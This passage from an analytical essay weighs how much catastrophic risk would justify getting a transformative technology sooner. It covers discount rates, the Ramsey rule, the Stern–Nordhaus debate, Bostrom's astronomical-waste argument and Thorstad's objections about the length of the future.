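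The 0.76% death rate is less than a third of the 2.5% yearly hazard that Bostrom gets from an average of 40 remaining years. At 2.5%, about 205 million people would die each year in a population of 8.2 billion. The figures differ because he assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, while most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. Both are compatible with an average of 40 years left, but the constant hazard moves many of the deaths into the near future. For a delay of a few years, 0.76% gives a better estimate of how many people would die waiting.

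If waiting would remove only part of the risk, that part, rather than the total risk, has to exceed the break-even figure. For example, a one-year delay that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4% saves an expected 82 million lives, more than the 62 million people who die in a year from all causes.

### Why drug approval is only a partial guide

Experience with drugs shows that delay can kill people just as a bad product can, although the people killed by delay are much harder to identify. It also supports adjusting caution to how much harm waiting would do. But it is reasonable to accept some mistakes in drug approval for several reasons that don't apply when a mistake could be a catastrophe.

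A drug can harm only a limited number of people, mostly those who take it. Even by the highest estimate, Vioxx killed about 62,000 people, roughly one for every 130,000 people alive today. Patients can also refuse a drug they consider too dangerous, but nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe.

Doctors and regulators can usually detect a bad drug and withdraw it. This can take far too long, as it did with Vioxx, but people are still alive to notice and correct the problem. The medical practice of exposing a few people first also works well for some other technologies, where a small trial would reveal a fault before it could do much damage. This practice offers little protection if the danger appears only when the technology is in full use.

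Regulators also make many separate decisions, so the benefits of good approvals can make up for the harm from bad ones. Suppose a hundred technologies each arrive one year early, and each saves a million lives but carries a 1.2-in-10,000 risk of killing everyone. If all goes well, they save 100 million people. But together they carry about a 1.2% risk of killing everyone, and the successful technologies could not make up for that.

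Even a very harmful drug leaves most people alive, and later generations are still born, whereas a catastrophe would prevent those generations from being born. The conversions above omit that loss because they count only people alive now. On the total view, if we assume a thousand further generations as in the earlier illustration, the loss from a catastrophe is nearly two thousand times larger, while the gain from arriving a year sooner hardly changes. The risk that saving a million lives can justify therefore falls from about 6 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million.

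## How discounting changes the value of time gained

If a technology would double the world's welfare, getting it ten years sooner justifies a 13% risk of catastrophe at a discount rate of 3%, but only a 0.5% risk at 0.1%. Economists have defended rates across this range and well above it. But they usually choose these rates to compare sums of money, and a rate that is appropriate for money can be much too high for lives.

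### The Ramsey rule

Many economists build up their discount rate from a formula they call the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who worked on the problem of how much a society should save in 1928:

discount rate = pure time preference + γ × growth rate

The growth rate is the yearly rise in consumption per person, and γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the benefit they get from one more dollar.

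Suppose pure time preference is 1%, consumption grows by 2% a year and γ is 1. The discount rate is then 3%. After 35 years people consume twice as much as now, so an extra dollar does them half as much good. Pure time preference removes 30% of what remains, so the dollar is worth about 35 cents today.

Only one of the three percentage points discounts welfare itself. The other two reflect how little a dollar adds to a rich person's welfare. The break-even formula compares amounts of welfare, so the right rate here is 1%. At that rate, ten years gained justify a risk of 4.8% rather than 13%.

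### Which reasons for discounting apply to lives

People discount the future for at least four reasons, and two of them don't apply to lives.

One reason for discounting is that later people will be richer. This makes an extra dollar less valuable to them, but it doesn't make their lives less valuable. Richer people also pay more for the same protection from death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. In his model, that multiple stays the same or rises as people get richer, as long as γ is at least 1. An analyst who values future lives at today's $250,000 a year and then discounts the total at 3% accounts for growth making a dollar less valuable, but not for growth raising the amount people would pay for protection from death.

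Another reason for discounting is that money earns a return. At 5% a year, $1 million grows to $4.3 million in thirty years. If saving a life costs $1 million at both dates, an investor can save four people later instead of one now. This is a good reason to invest the money, but only because four later lives are worth more than one present life, which is the opposite of discounting them. Nobody can invest the years of life that people lose while waiting for a technology. If earlier arrival makes the world richer and people invest some of the proceeds, that gain belongs in the estimate of the technology's benefits.

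The possibility of human extinction does give a reason to discount future lives, because nobody can benefit in 500 years if humanity has died out by then. The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% a year for this reason in his 2007 review of climate change. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, notes that this rate is an allowance for extinction rather than pure time preference. A 0.1% rate implies about a 90% chance that humanity survives a given century.

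The remaining reason is pure time preference. If later welfare counts for less simply because it is later, then later lives do too.

Tarsney concludes in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that over such long periods a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the moral considerations behind it. An analyst can avoid some confusion by accounting for growth when estimating future welfare and for extinction when assigning probabilities. Any remaining discount rate is then pure time preference and has to be defended as such.

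### Should later welfare count for less?

The main argument against pure time preference is impartiality. Curing a headache does as much good in one year as in another, provided the sufferer and the circumstances are the same. Greaves lists Ramsey among several early writers who treated this as a basic principle. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit challenges the common belief that it is acceptable for policymakers to care less about the remote effects of their actions, including deaths from escaped radiation.

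The economist Tyler Cowen argued that pure time preference can also rank an outcome as worse even though it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, and would be slightly happier in the next, with no effect on anyone else. At a rate of 1% a year, her life would get only 37% as much weight if she lived it a century later, so it would have to be 2.7 times as good to count equally.

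A constant discount rate also gives odd results for the past. At 3%, a death 500 years ago would count for as much as three million deaths today. Someone could avoid this by discounting only the future, but their judgements would then change as time passed. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts tomorrow's pleasures by 60%. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he no longer discounts either day, and he regrets the choice, as he could have predicted. Greaves considers this a milder fault than making a plan one expects to abandon.

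Defenders of pure time preference often appeal to partiality. Most people think a parent may care more about their own child than about a stranger's, and the economist Kenneth Arrow thought a generation could favour itself in a similar way. But as Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit pointed out in 1992, someone can count future welfare as equally valuable without being obliged to maximize total welfare. A parent may put their own child first while accepting that a stranger's child matters just as much.

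In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen takes partiality more seriously and suggests that moral philosophers may agree on a zero rate because they have neglected partiality. He also discusses Parfit's objection that partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms. For example, a parent may spend more on their own child's birthday than on a stranger's, but may not endanger the stranger's life to pay for the party. The objection is particularly strong for catastrophes, which are about as grave as harms can be. Partiality also fits poorly with a constant yearly rate. People alive today are hardly closer to the people of 2500 than to those of 3000, yet a 1% yearly rate gives the later group 148 times less weight.

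Arrow also argued that treating all generations equally demands too much of the present one. Under assumptions that looked plausible, he calculated that people with no pure time preference would have to save more than two thirds of their income for their successors, who would probably be richer anyway. Other economists replied that a higher γ or faster technical progress lowers the figure to a reasonable level.

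The worry about sacrifice is in one way more serious when deciding how long to wait for a technology, because some people would lose their lives rather than income. But limiting what the present generation must sacrifice doesn't require discounting. Someone could hold that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount without also holding that a life in 2500 is worth a small fraction of a life today.

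A more technical argument for discounting is that if the future is endless and nobody discounts it, total welfare may be infinite, in which case adding up welfare doesn't show which of two futures is better. Any positive rate solves the problem as long as welfare in each period stays below some maximum. The economist Partha Dasgupta noted that the rate can be arbitrarily small, so this argument can't support a rate of 1% over one of 0.001%.

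### Stern, Nordhaus and a survey of economists

Stern's review set off a long dispute with the economist William Nordhaus. Stern's discount rate was 1.4%, from 0.1% for the risk of extinction plus 1.3% growth multiplied by a γ of 1. *Discounting for climate change*, an earlier draft of Greaves's survey, gives Nordhaus's rate as 5%, from pure time preference of 1%, growth of 2% and a γ of 2. Others put his long-term rate at 4.5%. Climate damage of $1 million a century from now is worth about $247,000 today at Stern's rate and $6,700 at 5%. Stern concluded that governments should cut emissions heavily and at once, while Nordhaus favoured small cuts at first and larger ones later.

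Nordhaus argued that economists can observe the discount rate, because markets show what return people require for postponing consumption. He cited returns of around 6%. Even if the true rate were only 4%, Stern's figures for growth and γ would imply a pure time preference of 2.7%. Nordhaus also thought overriding the market was undemocratic, and accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

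But people who haven't been born yet don't buy or sell, so market rates leave out their preferences. Much of the evidence also concerns how people treat their own later welfare, which shows little about how they should treat other people's. In the draft, Greaves says that market returns can be a poor guide when investments harm third parties or when society saves too little. Whether a government should follow its voters' preferences anyway depends on what governments are for. The economist Stephen Marglin thought a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present members, but Arthur Pigou called the state a trustee for the unborn.

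Most of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates doesn't matter for lives. The rates differ by 3.6 percentage points, of which 2.7 come from growth and γ. If the welfare rate is 0.1% for Stern and 1% for Nordhaus, a ten-year gain from a technology that doubles welfare justifies a risk of 0.5% on Stern's figures and 4.8% on Nordhaus's. These risks still differ almost tenfold, but using Nordhaus's full 5% rate would raise the tolerable risk to about 20%.

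Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed academics who had published on discounting, to find out how widely economists disagree, and reported the results in *Discounting disentangled*. The survey asked each academic to recommend a rate for public projects that affect several generations, along with separate values for the parts of the Ramsey rule. About 180 people answered each question with a number.

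| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Growth in consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| γ | 1 | 1.35 |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% |

More than three quarters of the experts found a 2% discount rate acceptable. They agreed less about pure time preference, where the most common answer was zero but the highest was 8%.

Most of the experts weren't following the simple Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues applied the rule to each expert's own answers, the median result was 3%, one percentage point above the median recommendation, even though the medians themselves seem to fit the rule (0.5% plus 1.6% is 2.1%). Experts who mentioned uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature in their comments tended to recommend lower rates.

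The survey asked experts about projects whose benefits can be stated in money, so applying their 2% median to extinction goes beyond what they were asked. The ten-year gain justifies a 9% risk at 2%, and a 2.4% risk at 0.5%, the median for pure time preference.

### How discounting favours the gamble

Small differences in the rate become enormous over centuries. A life t years from now has a present weight of e<sup>−ρt</sup>. For a life 500 years ahead, this gives:

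| Discount rate | Present weight of one life | Deaths today that count as much as eight billion deaths then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.61 | 4.9 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 148 | 54 million |
| 3% | 1 in 3.3 million | 2,400 |

Someone who discounts lives at 3% a year should accept the death of everyone on Earth in 500 years to save 2,500 people today. Few people who use a 3% rate to evaluate roads and power stations would endorse that.

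Discounting also affects how much the choice between the total view and a person-affecting view matters. Suppose the population stays constant forever, everyone lives to 80, and people's ages today are evenly spread. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, people now alive have only 4% of all the discounted life-years that a catastrophe would destroy. Their share rises to 31% at a rate of 1% and 62% at 3%. Someone who holds the total view but discounts at 3% will often reach much the same decisions as someone who cares only about people already alive.

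If the technology would bring a lasting rise in welfare, a higher discount rate justifies taking more catastrophic risk to get it earlier. Delay loses a larger share of the technology's discounted value, because more of that value falls in the early years, and the future that a catastrophe would destroy counts for less. In the next table, the world's present welfare is 1 unit a year and the technology would add 1 more.

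| Discount rate | Share of the technology's value lost in a ten-year wait | Cost of the wait | Loss from a catastrophe | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.95 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5 | 200 | 4.8% |
| 3% | 26% | 8.6 | 67 | 13% |

As the discount rate rises, the loss from waiting falls slightly, because the ten years of lost benefits are also in the future. The loss from a catastrophe falls thirtyfold. A higher rate therefore justifies more risk mainly because it makes a catastrophe seem less bad, and delay seems worse only by comparison.

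Jones finds the same pattern in a model where the technology makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives. In that model, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero. Discounting can instead favour delay if the benefit is mostly extra years of life in the distant future, while the risk of dying at launch is immediate.

Bostrom's 2003 paper assumes that nobody discounts future welfare, and even a low discount rate greatly changes its conclusions. Bostrom thought that delay would still waste an enormous amount of value with some discounting, but his claim that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years requires a rate extremely close to zero. If nearly all future welfare depends on the technology and the risk is small to begin with, the same reduction is worth a delay of about ten years at an annual rate of 0.1%,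 one year at 1%, and four months at 3%.

### Counting the same hazard twice

A constant hazard rate has the same mathematical form as a discount rate. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, the probability that the world still exists after t years is e<sup>−0.001t</sup>, which is also the weight that a 0.1% discount rate gives to welfare in that year. An analyst can therefore include the hazard in either the probabilities or the discount rate, but including it in both would count it twice.

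It is easy to count extinction risk twice by accident. Someone might build a model with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, then add Stern's 0.1% because it looks like a cautious, nearly neutral discount rate. Stern's figure already represents the risk of extinction, so adding it reduces the weight on welfare 500 years ahead from the correct 61% to 37%.

People's ordinary risk of dying can also be counted twice. Jones starts with a 1% rate that already takes births into account, then adds a mortality rate of 1% a year, for a combined rate of 2%. If an analyst had already raised the starting rate to 2% because people might not live to enjoy the future, adding mortality again would bring the combined rate to 3%. For a ten-year gain that doubles welfare, this mistake would raise the break-even risk from 9% to 13%.

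A hazard should also stay out of the discount rate if the technology would change that hazard. A fixed rate treats the danger as the same before and after launch, so it leaves out the benefit of reducing the danger. If a technology would halve the yearly chance of extinction, the model needs one hazard rate before launch and half that rate afterward. The risk from the launch itself has to stay separate too, since a decision-maker can't weigh it against the benefits if it is already included in the discount rate.

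### When the right rate is uncertain

Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that people who are unsure which discount rate to use should average the weights that the possible rates give to a future benefit, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose someone thinks 0.1% and 3% are equally likely to be right. A benefit 500 years ahead has a weight of 0.61 at the lower rate and practically zero at the higher one, so its average weight is 0.30. A constant rate of 0.24% would give the same weight. The equivalent constant rate is 0.74% for a benefit 100 years ahead and 1.4% for one ten years ahead. The further away the benefit is, the closer the equivalent rate gets to the lowest rate the person considers possible.

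This affects the gamble because the losses from waiting fall within the next few years, while a catastrophe destroys both the near and distant future. Averaging the losses under the two rates in the same way gives 9.3 for the ten-year wait and 1,033 for the catastrophe, so the break-even risk is 0.9%. Using the average of the two rates, 1.55%, would have given 7%. Even a modest chance that the low rate is correct can greatly reduce the risk worth taking.

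The economist Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that Weitzman's result depends on the date at which the analyst averages values. Weitzman averaged what a future benefit is worth today. If an analyst instead averages what a present benefit would be worth at the future date, the equivalent rate rises over time toward the highest possible rate. In the draft of her survey, Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, although economists still disagree about why and under what conditions.

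Most of that work concerns uncertainty about facts such as future growth. Much of the uncertainty in the gamble is about ethics, and Greaves knew of no detailed study that applied the method to doubts about pure time preference. The 0.9% figure depends on the assumption that a unit of present welfare is equally important whichever rate is right. This assumption seems natural, but others could give a much higher figure.

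Declining rates can also lead people to change their plans even when they have learned nothing new. A trade-off between two distant dates looks different once those dates are close, because a higher rate then applies to them. A government that sets a launch date thirty years ahead may later want to move it, even if the risks and benefits are what it expected.

### Does the case for speed depend on pure time preference?

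Suppose a technology would double welfare, and launching it now rather than in ten years carries a 3% risk of catastrophe that waiting would remove. For someone with a 1% rate of pure time preference, the break-even risk is 4.8%, so launching now is justified. Someone who rejects pure time preference and discounts only for a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction gets a break-even risk of 0.5% and should wait, even if the two agree on every fact about the technology. An argument for launching now that depends on pure time preference therefore gives someone who rejects pure time preference no reason to accept the risk.

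Some arguments for speed avoid this weakness. A launch risk of 0.3% would be acceptable at both rates. An advocate could also argue that the world faces other serious dangers while it waits, or that people now alive have a special claim to be saved. In a simple now-or-never choice, the discount rate cancels out.

Advocates of discounting can reply that governments routinely discount. In 2003, British guidance combined pure time preference of 1.5% with growth of 2% and a γ of 1, which gives a discount rate of 3.5% for effects in the first thirty years. French guidance in 2005 used 4%. If democratic governments use discounting to decide about hospitals and flood defences, it may seem arbitrary to forbid it for new technologies.

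The French rate, however, contained no pure time preference. It was 2% growth multiplied by a γ of 2, so it gives no support for discounting lives. At the British figure of 1.5%, the ten-year gain would justify a risk of 7%, about half the risk it would justify at 3%. Both governments also lowered their rates for the distant future, France to 2% beyond thirty years and Britain eventually to 1%.

Governments don't always discount the future. Arrow observed that rules on nuclear waste require the chance of a leak over the next ten thousand years to be very small, which makes sense only if people that far in the future count almost fully. Even a modest discount rate would give virtually no weight to deaths beyond the first few hundred years.

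The Ramsey rule is also meant for small changes, such as a road that makes a growing economy slightly richer. It takes the future population and its income as given, but a catastrophe would remove both. For changes that large, an analyst has to compare total welfare in each possible future, and the growth term no longer belongs in the discount rate. Anyone who still uses 3% has to defend nearly all of it as pure time preference, which is about six times the median rate of pure time preference in Drupp and colleagues' survey.

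## Why a very long future puts safety before speed

For someone who gives later welfare full weight, the value of getting a technology a year sooner depends on how long people will have to use it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered an extreme case, the technology that would let people settle other star systems. Sections I to III end by recommending caution, though they start with a seemingly overwhelming argument for haste.

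### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom begins with the unused energy that stars give off. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and supposes that an average star could support 10 billion people. The supercluster could then hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If each lives for a century, more than 10<sup>13</sup> (ten trillion) potential lives are lost for every second that people delay settling it. That is over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

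This is his most conservative count. He also considers people whose minds run on computers. He estimates that one star could power 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup> at most, so each star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. Across the supercluster, each second of delay would mean about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10<sup>29</sup>. For a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, speeding up technology seems to do more good than almost anything else.

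### The ten-million-year figure

Extinction would lose all of those seconds. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. That comparison lies behind Bostrom's claim that one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of over ten million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the settled future would last a billion years:

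- One extra percentage point of survival adds 1% × 1 billion = 10 million expected years.
- A delay of 10 million years takes away the same amount.

One year of delay therefore loses a billionth of the future, so getting the technology a year sooner justifies a risk of at most one in a billion. Getting it ten years sooner justifies a risk of at most one in 100 million. With a 0.1% discount rate and a technology that doubles welfare, getting it ten years sooner justified a risk of 0.5%, which is 500,000 times higher.

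The size of the population doesn't change how much risk a year's delay is worth. On the conservative count, a year's delay loses about 10<sup>21</sup> lives and a billion-year future contains 10<sup>30</sup>, so a one-in-a-billion chance of losing that future also means an expected loss of 10<sup>21</sup> lives. Counting simulated minds would multiply both losses by the same amount. Safety comes first because the future is long, even though the enormous numbers make delay look ruinous.

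Bostrom goes slightly too far when he writes that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on when that happens. A policy that cut the risk by one in ten billion would justify only about five weeks of delay. His simpler rule, that utilitarians should minimize existential risk, works as long as the policies change the risk by much more than that.

### Galaxies moving out of reach

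Waiting could lose us more than this if resources disappear in the meantime. As the universe expands, some galaxies move permanently beyond the reach of any spacecraft each year. Ord (2020) estimates this loss at about one part in five billion a year in *The precipice*.

A rough calculation supports his figure. Light leaving the Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a boundary called the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places this boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, which corresponds to a present distance of roughly 16 billion light-years. (Redshift measures how much the universe's expansion has stretched the light from a distant object.) *The expanding universe* (2017) explains that the boundary closes in on us over time when measured in present-day distances. It currently moves one light-year closer each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so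 the fraction lost each year is 3 ÷ 16 billion, or about one part in 5.3 billion.

At Ord's rate, one percentage point of risk is worth about 50 million years of delay. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same comparison in reply to technologists who argue that humanity loses a galaxy for each year without advanced AI. Humanity could lose the whole cosmos if it goes extinct, so the overview recommends developing AI slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% a century. At Ord's rate, removing even a one-off risk of 0.001% would be worth a delay of about 50,000 years.

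### Speeding up development or changing its course

The philosopher Nick Beckstead generalized Bostrom's conclusion. His *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) argues that the general course of development over the coming millions or billions of years matters most. His *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* separates three benefits a good action can have. Saving a child's life, for example, has a "proximate" benefit, mainly for the child. It may also speed up development, perhaps by making the country's economy grow very slightly faster. And it may change the course of development, which Beckstead calls a trajectory change. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change.

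Beckstead judges actions mainly by how they are likely to change humanity's long-term course, so speed matters little in itself. If a technology could lock in humanity's values for millions of years, a delay that improved those values might be worthwhile even if it did nothing to prevent extinction.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, expresses the contrast mathematically. He draws a curve of the value humanity achieves each year, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Advancing all progress by Δ years moves the curve to the left. If humanity will end on a fixed date, people skip Δ years at today's value and get Δ more at the final value:

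gain ≈ (final yearly value − present yearly value) × Δ

This formula doesn't include the length of the future. Reducing near-term extinction risk, however, raises the expected value of every later year, so its benefit grows with the length of the future. Suppose humanity would last a million years, which is typical for a species, and would spend most of that time at a high, steady level of value. Advancing everything by a year would then be about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the present dangers. Ord thinks improving the chance of survival is much easier, since a one-year advance might take an effort comparable to a year's work by everyone alive.

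### If progress also brings the end nearer

The gain in Ord's formula disappears if advancing progress also brings forward the end of humanity. Suppose the world produces 1 unit of value this year and 100 in its final year. If the end comes on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year gains 99 units. If the end also comes a year sooner, advancing progress loses this year's unit and gains nothing. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best music sooner but hears one fewer song.

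An asteroid or the death of the sun might end humanity at a fixed time. Advancing progress would bring the end nearer if humanity is going to destroy itself with a weapon it has yet to invent, or use up resources it needs. Ord argues that the past benefits of advancing progress can't settle whether it is good or bad, because nobody knows which kind of ending to expect. An advance could still be worthwhile if it skips some of the danger that people would have faced in the year it removes.

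If humanity is bound to end a fixed number of years after a technology arrives, delaying the technology by a year adds a year of life as it is now and doesn't reduce total welfare. Someone who doesn't discount the future then has no reason to take any risk to get the technology sooner.

### Do people who might never exist count?

Bostrom's calculation counts lives that would never begin if humanity died out. In section IV of his paper, he concludes that people who hold a person-affecting view, which leaves those lives out, have much more reason to hurry.

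But even a very small concern for future people restores the argument. Suppose a potential life counts for only a trillionth as much as a life today. On Bostrom's conservative count, a year's delay then means losing the equivalent of a billion lives, plus the 62 million people who die each year, while extinction means losing the equivalent of 10<sup>18</sup>. The extinction risk worth accepting to gain a year is still about one in a billion. Present deaths make up most of the loss from delay only if a potential life counts for less than about a ten-trillionth as much as a life today.

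People who reject utilitarianism can still accept the argument. Bostrom points out that it also works for people who value friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as these goods don't lose value by coming later or by being plentiful. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Greaves and William MacAskill, likewise claims that the priority of the far future follows from a broad range of moral views. But the argument fails on some views, such as the view that what matters is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, because a longer future of the same quality wouldn't raise that average.

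Beckstead thinks a version of the argument doesn't need the disputed claim that creating extra people is good. This version relies on making future lives better instead of more numerous. But it gives a stronger reason to improve the future than to prevent extinction, because people who never exist can't have better lives.

### Will the future be long?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts the total view for the sake of argument but questions whether the future will be long. Many people who consider preventing extinction overwhelmingly important also think the danger is high today. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If such a risk persisted at a constant 20% a century, the expected value of the future would be only four times the value of the present century. Removing all of this century's risk would add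 no more than the value of one extra century, because the danger would return in the next.

The same reasoning changes how much risk speed can justify. If the yearly hazard is constant, the world's expected remaining life is one divided by that hazard, as it is for a person. The risk worth taking to gain a year is therefore about equal to the hazard. The table assumes that the technology would supply nearly all future value and leave the hazard unchanged (own arithmetic).

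| Expected length of the future | Risk justified by one year gained | Delay justified by removing one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| 1,000 years (0.1% yearly hazard) | 1 in 1,000 | 10 years |
| 100 years (1% yearly hazard) | 1 in 100 | 1 year |

A 1% yearly hazard is extreme, since humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. Thorstad's 20% a century is about 0.22% a year. At that rate, gaining one year justifies a risk of roughly 1 in 450. Someone who expects that level of danger to last forever has no reason to use Bostrom's exchange rate, even on the total view.

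The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth as much as 16 centuries like the present one. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

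Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. New technology made the present dangerous, and later technology will probably be more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would make the world thousands of times safer. A world government would have more people to protect than any national government does, but only twenty times as many as a country with 5% of the world's population. Thorstad therefore thinks unity could make safety at most twenty times as important to the governments of countries that size or larger, such as India and China, which each have more than 15%. He leaves aside the possibility that AI would end the danger.

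Assuming a constant hazard also means being very confident about the distant future. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 gives humanity only a 10<sup>−43</sup> chance of surviving another million years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that assigning a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years would be overconfident.

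Thorstad's objection favours speed only if people are almost certain of its assumption that the danger will stay high. If there is a 1% chance that the future lasts a billion years and a 99% chance that it lasts a hundred, its expected length is still about ten million years. A year gained then justifies a risk of only one in ten million.

### The value of later years

A long future might contain few people. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Extinction would then mean the loss of at most about 38 billion lives, including those of people alive now. If a year's delay leads to 62 million deaths, the highest tolerable extinction risk for arriving a year earlier is about 1 in 600. But the projection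 assumes that low birth rates persist for centuries, and it leaves out digital minds. A technology that greatly extended life or allowed people to settle space could easily make it wrong.

Bostrom's exchange rate also assumes that a year in the distant future is worth about as much as an earlier one. If half of all achievable value were available only in the next million years, each year of delay would lose about one part in two million. One percentage point of risk would then equal 20,000 years of delay instead of ten million. That is still far longer than any delay under discussion.

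Growth in yearly value makes less difference. Ord suggests that humanity's resources might grow with the cube of time as people spread through space. If yearly value grew the same way until a fixed end a billion years from now, a one-year delay would lose the final and most valuable year, which would contain four billionths of the total. According to a comment on Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a rapid expansion followed by a ceiling is more realistic. Yearly value would then be roughly constant for most of the future, so Bostrom's calculation would be nearly right.

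Speed would matter much more only if nearly all value fell within a short peak that people could miss by being late. Ord thinks the peak would have to be extremely high and narrow for earlier arrival to matter as much as reducing existential risk.

### Can anyone reduce the risk?

Bostrom's exchange rate gives the value of a percentage point of safety, but people still have to find a way to gain one. Thorstad thinks estimates of the benefit often assume too much control over the future. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years and valued reducing risk by one-millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives. If this means raising the chance of lasting the whole billion years from zero to one in 100 million, the risk in each of ten million centuries has to fall below about two in a million, and nobody today can control the dangers over that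 span.

This matters less for a launch risk, which people face only once. If waiting removes a 1% risk that a technology kills everyone at launch, the chance of reaching each later century rises by the same proportion. The benefit still depends on how dangerous those later centuries are, as the table above shows.

Thorstad also applies his criticism to an estimate of the cost of preventing engineered pandemics. In one model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, spending $250 billion to cut the risk by 1% would save life-years for between 12.5 cents and $5 each. When Thorstad assumes that total extinction risk is 20% a century and that the spending reduces the pandemic risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000 per life-year. He estimates that the best global health charities save a life-year for about $100. A person who wants to do the most good might therefore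 fund those charities instead, and perhaps also support faster medical research.

Effects on risk are hard to measure too. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds only weak evidence that faster science raises extinction risk by a meaningful amount, and gives about even odds that faster science can reduce it. It therefore recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals. But at an exchange rate of one in a billion per year, an effect on risk far too small to detect could outweigh the benefit of speed. That effect could raise or lower risk, so the exchange rate gives no guidance without a reason to think that speed makes the world more dangerous.

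### Small chances of a vast gain

Suppose delaying the technology by a year has a 1 in 500 million chance of preventing human extinction. If the technology could have prevented every death, 62 million people would die during the wait. By Bostrom's reasoning, people should still accept the delay. Many people would refuse, even if they agreed with every number.

Some philosophers say that very small probabilities should carry little or no weight, however large the possible gain. Thorstad lists this among several objections to spending on extinction risk, along with reluctance to gamble when the probabilities are unclear. Defenders of expected value can reply that small chances often matter. For example, a safety rule that is very unlikely to save any particular person may still be worth having because it protects millions. This reply is weaker for a single choice about the whole world, because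 the choice isn't repeated often enough for rare successes to make up for many failures.

Disputes about AI seldom depend on such small probabilities. If waiting ten years would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, there is a 1-in-100 chance that the wait saves humanity. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million can still take this one seriously. They would reject only the most extreme use of Bostrom's exchange rate, which would justify a ten-year delay to avoid a risk of slightly more than one in 100 million.

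### How long a delay the argument allows

Taken literally, the argument implies that people should wait almost ten million years for a technology if waiting would remove a 1% risk of extinction. At the present rate, about 620 trillion people would die without the technology during the wait, and for everyone now alive the delay would be the same as never getting it.

Some people who care about the future also find this too demanding. Arrow's objection to saving most of one's income for later generations applies even more strongly to giving up years of life. Thorstad mentions philosophers who think people may favour their own projects, or who put duties to repair past injustice ahead of benefits to the far future. *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, raises the worry that people could keep making sacrifices as long as they discover "ever vaster possible tomorrows". A commenter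 replies that the reachable universe is finite, so there must be some last tomorrow to save for. That limits the sacrifices, but they could still go on for millions of years.

Waiting that long would also be dangerous. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that something else wipes out humanity, and the new technology would end that danger. Over ten million years, humanity would have only about a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving to use it. Removing a 1% launch risk would justify a wait of about 10,000 years. If the yearly danger were 0.1%, the justified wait would be only about ten years.

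## Now-or-never models for people alive today

If only the interests of people alive today count, delaying a technology by more than a lifetime amounts to giving it up. Even a ten-year delay would deny it to the roughly 7.6% of them who would die in the meantime.

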